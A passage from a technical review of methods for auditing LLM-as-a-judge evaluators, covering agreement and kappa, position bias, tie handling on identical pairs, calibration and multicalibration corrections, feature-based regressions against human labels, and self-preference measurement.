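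On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement with the human verdicts was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge by kappa, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Chance agreement doesn't explain most of the gap between raw agreement (84.9%) and kappa (0.511) on MT-Bench, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If raters use the three verdicts (A, B and tie) equally often, they agree by chance a third of the time, and kappa would be (0.849 − 0.333)/0.667, or 0.77. For kappa to be 0.511, chance agreement would have to be 69%. More likely, their raw agreement leaves out pairs that the humans called ties, while kappa seems to include them. Much of the gap would then come from judges failing to match human ties. A team that reports both figures should compute them on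 the same items.

The ranking of judges by kappa also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B placed fifth on MT-Bench and near the bottom on JudgeBench, a drop of 14 places according to the paper's abstract and 15 according to the main text. Small differences in kappa can move a judge many places on MT-Bench, where all 21 kappas lie between 0.376 and 0.511, compared with 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro came first or second on all three benchmarks.

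The table below shows six of the judges. Test-retest reliability is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and can handle more than two runs. An alpha of 1 means that all runs gave the same verdicts. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose verdict changed when their order changed. Norman and colleagues show every pair in both orders and define position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts won by one position.

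| Judge | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.038 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.047 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.004 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.020 |

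Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the two highest reliabilities in the study and the two largest position biases. They were the only judges with both reliability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10. A team that ran only the repeat test would have ranked them as the two best.

The position-bias figures don't fit the flip rates, however. If every verdict names a winner, a pair whose winner stays the same after a swap gives each position one win. Only flipped pairs can favour a position, so the bias can't exceed half the flip rate. For Qwen 3 8B that limit is 0.095, about half the reported 0.192. Ties may explain the difference, because MT-Bench allows them and a tie lowers the share of wins for both positions. If so, the reported figure partly measures how often a judge declares a tie. The main finding still holds, since Qwen 3 8B's verdict almost never changed on a repeat but changed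 on nearly a fifth of MT-Bench pairs after a swap.

Noise can also flip a verdict after a swap, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without the repeat test. MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B had almost the same flip rate on MT-Bench, but individual runs differed from the majority verdict 5.7% of the time for MiniMax and only 0.5% for Qwen. Noise therefore explains a good part of MiniMax's flips and almost none of Qwen's.

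Position bias also depends on the items. Across the 17 judges that the paper tabulates, the average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench. In the equation, the order determines the verdict only when $p$ outweighs $\Delta + b + w$, which happens more often when a judge can barely tell the responses apart. But the two strongest judges on JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped less often on it than on MT-Bench. An auditor should therefore run the swap test on pairs as difficult as the ones the judge will compare in use.

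All the runs used temperature 0, so the reliability figures leave out most sampling noise. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1. They also turned off or limited the judges' reasoning where they could, and don't claim that their results hold with reasoning on.

One recommended protocol consists of at least three repeats at temperature 0, a swap test, and kappa on at least two benchmarks. A judge with reliability above 0.95 should also have a position bias below 0.10 before a team calls it reliable. Running the repeats at temperature 0 makes sense only if the team will also use the judge at that setting.

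### Pairs with nothing to choose between

When both responses are identical, any verdict other than a tie is an error. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors "dark current", after the signal a camera sensor produces in darkness. The test needs a judge that can declare a tie. If the judge must pick a winner, the auditor can only check whether it picks both positions equally often.

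A judge that makes no errors on $n$ duplicate pairs may still have a true error rate above zero. If the pairs are independent, the 95% upper limit is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that a judge's error rate on identical pairs is below 5%, you need 59 pairs without an error from the judge. To show that it is below 1%, you need 299. In one test by Usami and colleagues, the judge gpt-oss-120b preferred one of two identical copies in 2 of 102 pairs. The observed error rate was 2%, but the upper confidence limit was 6%, so the judge missed their 5% requirement.

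Blank responses need to be counted separately from ordinary text. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 duplicate pairs of ordinary text but picked a winner on all 80 pairs of empty or whitespace-only responses. Pooling the results gives an error rate of 67%, which reflects how the system handles blank input rather than how the judge compares answers.

Usami and colleagues then showed the judge 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, presenting each pair in both orders. They sorted the results by whether the same answer won twice, the same position won twice, or the judge picked a winner in one order and declared a tie in the other.

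| Judge | Same response won twice | Same position won twice | Winner in one order only | Tie in both orders | False-preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 26% |

The false-preference rate is the share of all calls in which the judge named a winner, so a pair with a winner in only one order counts as half. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate is $(0 + 5 + 21/2)/60$, or 26%.

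Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B have nearly the same rate of false preferences, but for different reasons. Almost all of Llama's come from position, so declaring a tie whenever the two orders disagree would remove them. That rule wouldn't remove the 27 cases where Qwen2.5-14B chose the same answer in both orders. Nobody independently checked that the answers were equally good, so these choices could reflect a bias towards some feature of the answers or a real difference in quality that the requirements didn't cover. Most of Qwen2.5-32B's false preferences appeared in only one order, as one would expect if a slight lean sometimes pushes a near-tie over the threshold.

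All three judges declared a tie on every duplicate pair of ordinary text. According to the equation, a position bias as strong as Llama's should also appear with duplicates, but it didn't. Recognising an exact copy is probably easier than recognising that two different answers are equally good. Passing the duplicate test is therefore weak evidence that a judge has no position bias.

Researchers can prove that two different responses are equally good if the responses are programs. Usami and colleagues built 96 small coding tasks, each with two correct programs written differently, and ran both programs on every allowed input. Three newer judges declared a tie on all 96 pairs in both orders but still reliably preferred a correct program to a faulty one. The tasks came from only eight simple templates, so the result may not carry over to ordinary code.

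A judge that always declared a tie would pass all of these tests, so an auditor also needs pairs with a clear winner. When one answer met one more requirement than the other, Qwen2.5-32B picked the better answer 94% of the time. A stricter prompt cut the judge's false-preference rate on the equal pairs from 26% to zero, but it also lowered the 94% to 50%, because the judge declared ties instead.

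The main experiment, on 102 new items from RewardBench 2, showed the same trade-off. Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B a neutral prompt and a strict one. Neither judge preferred one duplicate to the other under either prompt. To pass the second part of the test, a judge had to pick the benchmark's preferred answer often enough that the lower confidence limit for that rate was at least 75%. Both judges passed with the neutral prompt and failed with the strict one, although Qwen3.6-35B failed narrowly, with a lower limit of 74.5%.

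For Qwen2.5-32B, the strict prompt raised the number of ties from 1 to 67 in 204 calls but cut wrong choices from 35 to 16. A team that can send ties to a human reviewer might prefer the strict prompt. Ties are a disadvantage in best-of-n selection, which has to return one response.

Replies that don't follow the required format should also be counted separately. In another test, the judge Devstral Small 2 wrapped 211 of its 612 replies in code markers that the parser rejected. Dropping such replies would leave an unrepresentative sample.

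If a judge grades one response at a time and so has no pair to compare, an auditor can test it by removing the content. Contextual Calibration, an earlier method, submits a placeholder such as "N/A" and records which labels the model favours. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) ask the judge for a random number within the scoring range. A judge with no preference for particular numbers would give each the same probability, so deviations from equal probabilities measure the preference.

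Asato and colleagues then measured this preference with the task instruction included and adjusted five open models' scores for it. The average rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.62 to 0.72 on sentence similarity, mostly because of one model, and from 0.34 to 0.38 on summaries. On ratings of assistant answers, it rose only from 0.130 to 0.138. A judge's preference for certain numbers in a random draw therefore only roughly predicts how it will score real text.

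### Rewording the instruction

Repeats keep the instruction fixed, so they don't reveal error caused by its wording. To measure that error, an auditor can write several paraphrases of the instruction and score the same responses under each. With $N$ responses and $R$ wordings, the variance due to wording is approximately the variance of the $R$ wordings' average scores minus $1/N$ of the residual variance.

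*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) simulated this design with 210 responses and three wordings. One simulated judge always gave the same verdict under a given wording, so it would have scored as perfectly reliable on the repeat test. On average, the rewording design estimated this judge's wording variance almost exactly (0.177 against a true value of 0.175). But the estimates from single studies had a standard deviation of 0.183, about as large as the variance itself. With $R$ wordings, the relative error is roughly $\sqrt{2/(R-1)}$, which is about 100% for three wordings and 47% for ten.

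It is cheaper to compute a reliability coefficient from a single run, and some teams do, but such a coefficient may not describe the judge at all. Zhu shows this for KR-20, which measures how consistently the lines of a checklist rank responses. For $K$ yes-or-no lines,

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the share of responses that pass line $j$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. If responses that pass one line tend to pass the others, the totals spread out and the coefficient rises.

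Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short science answers against ten-line checklists. The answers were constructed so that the correct verdict on every line was known. On the 180 answers with readable output, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would also have scored 0.52, so this figure can't be taken as the judge's reliability.

KR-20 depends mainly on how much the test answers vary. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only the spread of quality among the answers. The near-match on the real answers was partly luck. Independent errors would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered within answers, which raised it again.

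KR-20 also did not reveal that the judge was lenient. The judge accepted 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked and rejected only 0.1% of those it contained, which added almost half a point to the average total out of ten. Measuring these two error rates requires labels.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, try to separate the judge from the responses by varying the prompt slightly. They give a judge the original prompt and versions with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. For prompt version $p$ and response $j$, they model the probability of a rating of at least $k$ as

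$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \sigma\big(\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})\big)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the quality of the response, which is the same for all versions. Each version has its own sharpness $\alpha_p$ and its own thresholds $\beta_{pk}$ for moving from one rating to the next. If a version changes the ratings, the change appears in $\alpha_p$ or $\beta_{pk}$, not in the estimated quality.

Choi and colleagues reduce the fitted model to two numbers. The first, prompt consistency, groups responses by the rating they received, measures how much $\theta$ varies within the groups, and compares this variation across prompt versions. They accept a coefficient of variation below 0.10. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of the variance in estimated quality that reflects differences between responses and not estimation error:

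$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat\theta)}{\text{Var}(\hat\theta) + E[\text{error variance}]}$$

They accept values above 0.7 and read lower ones as a sign that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

None of the seven models tested met both limits on every criterion. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated images, its coefficient of variation was at least 1.0 on every criterion, ten times the limit, while its marginal reliability was above 0.9. Across all judges, marginal reliability for image ratings ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, yet the judges' scores barely correlated with human scores. High marginal reliability therefore doesn't show that a judge measures what people care about.

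A low $\rho$ doesn't show that the judge is incapable either, because the formula depends on how much the responses differ in quality. Zhu makes this objection, and the results of Choi and colleagues support it. When the judges rated whether dialogues were understandable, all seven had a $\rho$ between 0.34 and 0.53, though most had a much higher $\rho$ for other qualities of the same dialogues. The yes-or-no scale may explain this, or nearly all the dialogues may have been understandable. Changing the scale for three other criteria from three points to five raised $\rho$ to at least 0.90 for every judge. The judges were the same models, so capability can't explain the increase.

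Prompt consistency is the more useful of the two numbers, but it can miss a change in severity. If one wording raised every rating by one level, the responses within each rating group could vary as much as before. The change would appear in the thresholds $\beta_{pk}$ or, more simply, in the average rating under each wording. Choi and colleagues also make only small changes to the prompt, because they consider a full paraphrase a new instrument that needs its own test. Zhu's design covers full paraphrases, which matter to a team that hasn't yet settled on a prompt.

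### Noise in the judged text

Random errors in the text being judged can push verdicts in one direction. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on judges that measure social bias. Each item asks a question that invites a stereotype but that the context doesn't answer, such as which of two named employees lacked stamina. Llama-3.1-8B writes the answers, and four judges, including Llama-3.1-8B itself, decide whether each answer picks the first person, the second person or neither. Ryu and colleagues added typing errors to about 30% of the words in 3,822 answers and compared each judge's verdicts before and after.

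| Judge | From "neither" to a named person | From a named person to "neither" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

If typing errors only made the judges less consistent, verdicts should have changed in both directions at similar rates. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 11% of the "neither" verdicts changed to a named person, and only about 0.1% changed the other way. The share of answers it classed as biased rose from 45% to 51%. The difference between the rates in the two directions was statistically significant for every judge except GPT-5.4.

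Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must understand the whole answer to conclude that it picks nobody, but that one readable fragment can be enough to suggest a name. The three open models always chose their most probable output, so sampling noise didn't cause the changes. A few odd questions didn't cause them either. When typing errors, informal spelling and missing punctuation were combined, Llama-3.1-8B changed more verdicts towards a named person than away from one on 41 of the 42 question templates.

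Ryu and colleagues didn't have people check that the altered answers kept their meaning, and they didn't test whether the newly chosen person matched the stereotype. The results show that typing errors make some judges more likely to classify an answer as choosing a person, but they don't show that typing errors make judges classify more answers as stereotyped.

Repeating the judgement wouldn't reveal this error, because each repeat uses the same misspelt text, and adding more misspelt answers wouldn't average it out. If one group of users makes more typing errors than another, a fragile judge could report more bias in that group's text even when the groups don't really differ. An auditor can check for this by having the judge score clean and misspelt copies of the same responses and counting the changes in each direction.

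## Checking a judge's errors against reference labels

Reference labels show both the number and the direction of a judge's errors. Suppose two judges each pass or fail the same 100 good and 100 bad responses.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses failed | 15 | 2 |
| Bad responses passed | 15 | 28 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| McNemar's chi-squared | 0 | 22.5 |

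The false-reject rate is the share of good responses that a judge fails, and the false-accept rate is the share of bad responses that it passes. Youden's J is one minus the sum of the two rates. It equals one for a perfect judge and zero for a judge that passes everything or flips a coin. J also determines how much a judge shrinks differences between systems. In the example from Lee and colleagues, where the measured pass rate was $0.3 + 0.6\theta$, the 0.3 is the false-accept rate and the 0.6 is J. Both judges in the table would shrink a true ten-point difference to seven.

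Neither accuracy nor J reveals that judge 2 is lenient, because both add the two kinds of error together. McNemar's test compares them:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Here $b$ is the number of bad responses passed and $c$ the number of good responses failed. If errors in the two directions were equally likely, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Judge 1 gets $0^2/30 = 0$. Judge 2 gets $26^2/30$, or about 22.5. A value at least that high would occur by chance in about two of every million tests.

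The difference matters most when bad responses are common. If a team filters 1,000 candidate answers and 900 of them are bad, judge 1 lets through 135 bad answers and 85 good ones, while judge 2 lets through 252 bad answers and 98 good ones.

McNemar's test compares the number of errors in each direction, not the error rates, so the result depends on the mix of good and bad responses. On 900 good and 100 bad responses, a judge that errs on 10% of each makes 90 false rejections and 10 false acceptances, which gives a chi-squared of 64. The judge passes too few responses overall (82%, compared with 90% for the labels), but it is no more likely to fail a good response than to pass a bad one. An auditor should report both error rates with the test. When there are few errors, the exact binomial version is safer. If seven of eight errors run in one direction, chi-squared is 4.5, which looks significant,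 but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 7% of the time.

### Errors that follow a feature

Judge 1 has no overall bias toward passing or failing responses, but the 15 bad responses it passed might all be long and the 15 good ones it failed might all be short. An auditor can check this by sorting the errors by a feature of the response, such as length.

Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs, states 80% confidence in every verdict and is right on 800. It picks the longer answer in 500 pairs and is right on 350 of them (70%). It picks the shorter answer in the other 500 and is right on 450 (90%). So 150 errors favour the longer answer and 50 favour the shorter one. McNemar's test also applies here, with "longer" and "shorter" in place of "pass" and "fail", and gives a statistic of $100^2/200 = 50$.

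In the earlier example of a judge with 85% confidence, the overall calibration figure hides a ten-point error in each group. An auditor can find these errors by drawing a separate calibration curve for each group, which plots accuracy against stated confidence. This judge's curve for all the pairs together is a single point on the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. The separate curves put one group's point below the diagonal and the other's above it.

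With 500 pairs per group, the 95% confidence intervals are about 66% to 74% and 87% to 93%, so neither includes the stated 80%. If each group had only 50 pairs, the first interval would be about 57% to 83%, so the auditor couldn't rule out that the judge was well calibrated on longer answers.

### How binning changes the calibration error

Expected calibration error depends on how the auditor sorts verdicts into confidence bins. Suppose a judge assigns 70% confidence to half of its verdicts and 90% to the other half, and is right 80% of the time in both halves. The calibration error is zero with a single bin, but ten percentage points with a separate bin for each confidence level.

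Too many bins have the opposite effect and inflate the measured error. If an auditor sorts 1,000 verdicts from a perfectly calibrated judge whose confidence is always close to 80% into ten bins of 100, chance alone produces an expected calibration error of about 3 points. With 100 bins of ten, it produces about 10 points. An auditor should choose the bins before seeing the results and compare the error with what a perfectly calibrated judge would get on a set of the same size. The auditor can estimate that figure with a simulation in which each verdict is right with a probability equal to the judge's stated confidence.

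The expected cumulative calibration error avoids bins. The auditor sorts the $n$ verdicts by confidence and keeps a running total of the differences between outcome and confidence:

$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(y_i - f_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if verdict $i$ was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $f_i$ is the stated confidence. The error is the highest value of $C_k$ minus the lowest, counting the starting value of zero. For the judge with 70% and 90% confidence, the total rises to about 0.05 over the first half, where the judge is underconfident, and falls back to zero over the second, so the error is about 0.05. The running total also varies by chance, so the error needs to be compared with the amount expected from chance alone.

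### Multicalibration

A judge may have several biases at once, but splitting the data by every combination of features can leave too few pairs in each group. Five yes-or-no features divide 1,000 pairs into 32 groups of about 31 pairs each, and an accuracy of 80% measured on 31 pairs has a margin of error of 14 points.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within many groups that can overlap. One pair could belong to both the group where the first answer is longer and the group where the first answer comes from the judge's own model family. Each group is checked as a whole, so it can still contain hundreds of pairs.

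Let $f(X)$ be the judge's stated probability that people prefer the first answer in pair $X$, and let $Y$ be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Let $g(X)$ be 1 if the pair belongs to a group and 0 otherwise. The judge is multicalibrated if, for every group $g$ and every confidence band $I$,

$$\left|E\big[(Y - f(X))\,g(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X) \in I\}\big]\right| \le \alpha\,\tau_g$$

where $\alpha$ is a small tolerance and $\tau_g = \sqrt{E[g(X)f(X)(1-f(X))]}$ measures how much outcomes in the group vary by chance. A judge that overrates length breaks this condition, because its probabilities are too high when the first answer is longer and too low when it is shorter.

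### CaLLM

*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) applies this idea to preference judges. CaLLM is a different framework from CALM. *Play Favorites* (2025), a paper on judges' bias towards themselves, describes CALM as measuring biases by deliberately altering responses.

CaLLM corrects a judge's confidence after the judge has given it, in four steps:

1. The judge states its probability that people would prefer the first answer.
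2. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that encodes its content, and CaLLM subtracts one list from the other.
3. Principal component analysis compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers.
4. An algorithm called MCGrad takes these numbers and the judge's probability, searches human-labelled pairs for regions where the judge is miscalibrated, and adjusts its probabilities there.

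Nobody has to tell CaLLM which biases to look for, but naming a group strengthens the guarantee. For a named group, the remaining bias within a confidence band is at most

$$\frac{\alpha\,\tau_g}{P(\text{pair is in the group and the band})}$$

The bound is looser for rare groups. If all probabilities are near 50% and fall in one band, the bound is $\alpha/(2\sqrt{p})$, where $p$ is the group's share of pairs. It is therefore five times as loose for a group with 1% of pairs as for a group with 25%.

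For an unnamed group, the bound has two more terms. Roughly, each multiplies a part of the judge's error by a part of the group membership that the correction fails to capture. Each term is small if either factor is small, so CaLLM can correct a bias even when it can't tell which pairs belong to the group. On PKU, a dataset of safety-related prompts, a classifier given the same inputs did no better than chance at identifying which pairs belonged to the position groups, yet CaLLM cut the position error from 12.3 points to 2.8.

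The correction can also change which answer wins. If a judge is ten percentage points overconfident when it picks the longer answer, 55% confidence in that answer becomes 45%, and the shorter answer wins. The paper proves a lower limit on the gain in accuracy. If CaLLM reverses 10% of verdicts and is 60% confident in the new ones on average, accuracy rises by at least 10% × (60% − 40%), or two percentage points, minus an allowance for any remaining miscalibration.

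The main experiments used Meta's open-weight model Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge on five datasets. The table shows the worst cumulative calibration error, in percentage points, among groups defined by which answer was longer. Temperature scaling is a simpler correction that divides all of a judge's log-odds by one constant.

| Dataset | Pairs | Raw judge | Temperature scaling | CaLLM | CaLLM, groups named | Accuracy, raw to CaLLM |
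|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 22.5 | 19.8 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 63% to 69% |
| Arena votes | 53,800 | 16.2 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 63% to 68% |
| PPE (user votes) | 10,200 | 16.1 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 64% to 67% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1 | 12.2 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 86% to 93% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 16.2 | 18.3 | 13.5 | 12.3 | 79% to 81% |

CaLLM reduced the errors for position by a median of 64%, for length by 60% and for model family by 46%. Four existing corrections, including averaging over both orders and controlling for length, reduced these errors by at most 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively. CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset and bias, and in 10 of 12 with Qwen 2.5-7B as the judge.

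Some of this improvement came from fixing general overconfidence rather than a particular bias. On the Arena votes, the raw judge's errors for position, length and family were all between 16.1 and 16.2 points, as one would expect from a judge that is overconfident everywhere. Temperature scaling alone reduced the family error to 4.7 points, and CaLLM reduced it to 2.6. The correction by group made much more difference for length, where temperature scaling left an error of 11.5 points and CaLLM left 4.5.

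The paper reports that CaLLM left no statistically significant miscalibration in 12 of the 14 combinations. This significance test is easy to pass on a small dataset. On MT-Bench, even the raw judge passed it for all three biases, despite errors of 12 to 16 points, because the groups were too small for the test to distinguish those errors from chance. CaLLM barely helped on MT-Bench, where it had fewer than 600 labelled pairs to learn from.

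MCGrad uses the content of the answers as well as the judge's confidence, so it may raise accuracy partly by learning what the human annotators like. It also learns any bias in their labels.

A judge can be perfectly calibrated within groups and still rely on a shortcut. Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, and a judge always picks it with 80% confidence. The judge uses only length, yet it is calibrated both overall and when pairs are grouped by which answer is longer. It makes 200 errors per 1,000 pairs, all in favour of the longer answer. McNemar's test would flag this bias, but a calibration check by length would not. A model trained against this judge would be rewarded for writing longer answers, whatever their quality.

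### Regressing judge-human differences on features

An auditor can adapt the earlier regression on preference labels to find features that a judge weights differently than people do. Holding the other features constant keeps a preference for bold text from being mistaken for a preference for length.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that people and the judge respond to the same underlying quality, but that the judge also gives extra weight to certain features:

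$$Z^{\text{judge}} = \beta Z^{\text{human}} + \gamma_1 x_1 + \dots + \gamma_d x_d$$

$Z^{\text{human}}$ and $Z^{\text{judge}}$ are scores on a log-odds scale, and $x_1$ to $x_d$ are features such as length. In a pairwise comparison, each is the second response's value minus the first's. A positive $\gamma$ means the judge favours the feature more than people do, and a negative $\gamma$ means it favours the feature less.

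The human score isn't observable, so Maia Polo and colleagues work backwards from the judge's. They obtain the judge's probability for each verdict, either directly from the model or by sampling 50 verdicts, and convert it into a score. They then fit the human labels to that score and the features. With only two possible verdicts and one feature, the fitted equation is

$$P(\text{human prefers B}) = \sigma\left(\frac{Z^{\text{judge}} - \gamma x}{\beta} - a\right)$$

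where $a$ is a constant. For example, suppose a judge gives response B a 73% chance of winning, which is a score of 1. If B's length advantage is one standard deviation and $\gamma$ is −0.54, the judge undervalues length. With $\beta = 1$ and $a = 0$, the human score is 1.54, and the chance that a person prefers B is 82%.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges on 5,000 single-turn queries from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). They started with 47 features, merged those that were closely correlated, and corrected for multiple tests. Three features differed significantly for all six judges, and no other feature did for any of them.

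| Judge | Length | Creativity and engagement | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −2.05 | −1.27 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.54 | −0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.02 | −0.64 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.61 | −1.10 | 0.77 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −1.17 | −0.78 | 0.66 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −1.20 | −0.77 | 0.62 |

All six judges favoured length and creativity less than the voters did, and bold text more. The length result also held on BigGen Bench, where people rated responses against detailed rubrics, with coefficients from −0.39 to −0.83. These judges may still prefer longer answers, just less strongly than people do. If a team uses Arena votes as its standard, penalising long answers could make its judge agree with those votes less.

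The coefficients in the table are in units of each judge's own score, and a judge that gives more extreme probabilities has a wider scale. The table therefore doesn't show that GPT-4.1-nano is four times as biased as GPT-4.1. The creativity coefficient is between 59% and 68% of the length coefficient for every judge, so much of the difference between judges may come from scale. Dividing by $\beta$ would put the coefficients on the human scale.

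Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the judges share biases because of similar training. Random error in the judges' scores could also produce part of the length result, because their equation has no term for it. If the score measures quality imperfectly and longer answers tend to be better, length helps predict the human label even after accounting for the judge's score. This makes the fitted $\gamma$ for length negative, even if the judge's errors are unrelated to length. Sampling 50 verdicts removes noise between calls, but not the patternless errors a judge makes on individual responses.

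A simpler method regresses the judge's rating minus the human rating on the features. Random error no longer distorts the coefficients, but they are distorted if the judge compresses differences in quality. For example, a judge that halves every difference underrates the best answers, so length gets a negative coefficient again if those answers tend to be long. Both regressions measure only associations, so to show that length itself changes a verdict, an auditor has to change the length and keep the quality the same.

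The features are also less useful for correcting a judge than for describing it. Rescaling the judge's scores with 20 to 320 labels and no features gave the largest improvements in predicting human ratings. On technical queries alone, none of the differences between judges and voters was statistically significant, though that sample was smaller.

### Self-preference

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs or those of related models, is harder to measure than length bias. A strong model's answers may actually be better, so a judge that often prefers its own answers isn't shown to be biased unless the comparison controls for quality.

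When answers can be checked, reference labels can show whether a judge that prefers its own answers is right to do so. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven models judge their own answers against those of seven other models on mathematics problems (MATH500), factual questions (MMLU) and coding tasks (MBPP+). They hid the models' names and showed each pair in both orders. Most self-preference in strong models was justified. On MATH500, for example, when exactly one answer was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was right 96.6% of the time.

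Self-preference becomes a problem when the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is correct. In such cases, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Stronger models generally chose their own wrong answers at a higher rate than weaker ones, though they also gave fewer wrong answers.

These percentages don't isolate self-preference, because they come from questions that the judge got wrong. A judge that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise a correct solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add a control. For the same question and the same better answer, they replace the judge's own inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model. The excess preference is

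$$\Delta = P(\text{judge picks its own inferior answer}) - P(\text{judge picks the other model's inferior answer})$$

They applied this control to 16 models and nine datasets, reproducing the experiments of four earlier papers. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Task | Questions | Picks own inferior answer | Excess over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 20 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
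| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 50 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 58 | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 324 | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 59 | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. Half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed either no self-preference or a preference against the judge's own answers.

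Although the average is small, some judges show large effects. On MATH500, the control reduced measured self-preference by an average of 99%, but that average combines negative results with an excess of 20 points for Qwen2.5-72B. Self-preference also varies by task. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, had none on MATH500 and a lot on MMLU. A team should therefore test its judge on the kind of task it will evaluate.

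Strong judges make few mistakes, so the samples are small. Qwen2.5-72B's excess on MATH500 is estimated from 20 questions, and its p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 30 points.

The control also depends on a fair match, and two wrong answers can be wrong to different degrees. However, Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only other models' answers with the same mistake. If the control answers come from the judge's own model family, subtracting the control result also removes any preference for related models. An auditor who wants to measure family preference should use control answers from unrelated models.

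The control also changes the results for one proposed remedy, which is to have judges reason at length before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they did this. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that the benefit was inconsistent and that self-preference seemed to rise in Qwen models. Reasoning may help a judge with hard questions in general without making it less biased towards its own answers.

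Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so researchers have to estimate quality another way. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as reference judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten. Two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. The paper defines self-preference as how often a judge picks its own answer in these pairs, minus a baseline from comparisons that exclude its own answers.

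Yang and colleagues first check that each judge can recognise large differences in quality, because a judge that chose at random would otherwise look perfectly fair. They show each judge 100 pairs in which one answer scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other, and exclude judges that pick the better answer less than 80% of the time.

In one study, more capable models often had at least as much self-preference as weaker ones. Having judges compare answers on one quality at a time, instead of giving an overall verdict, reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

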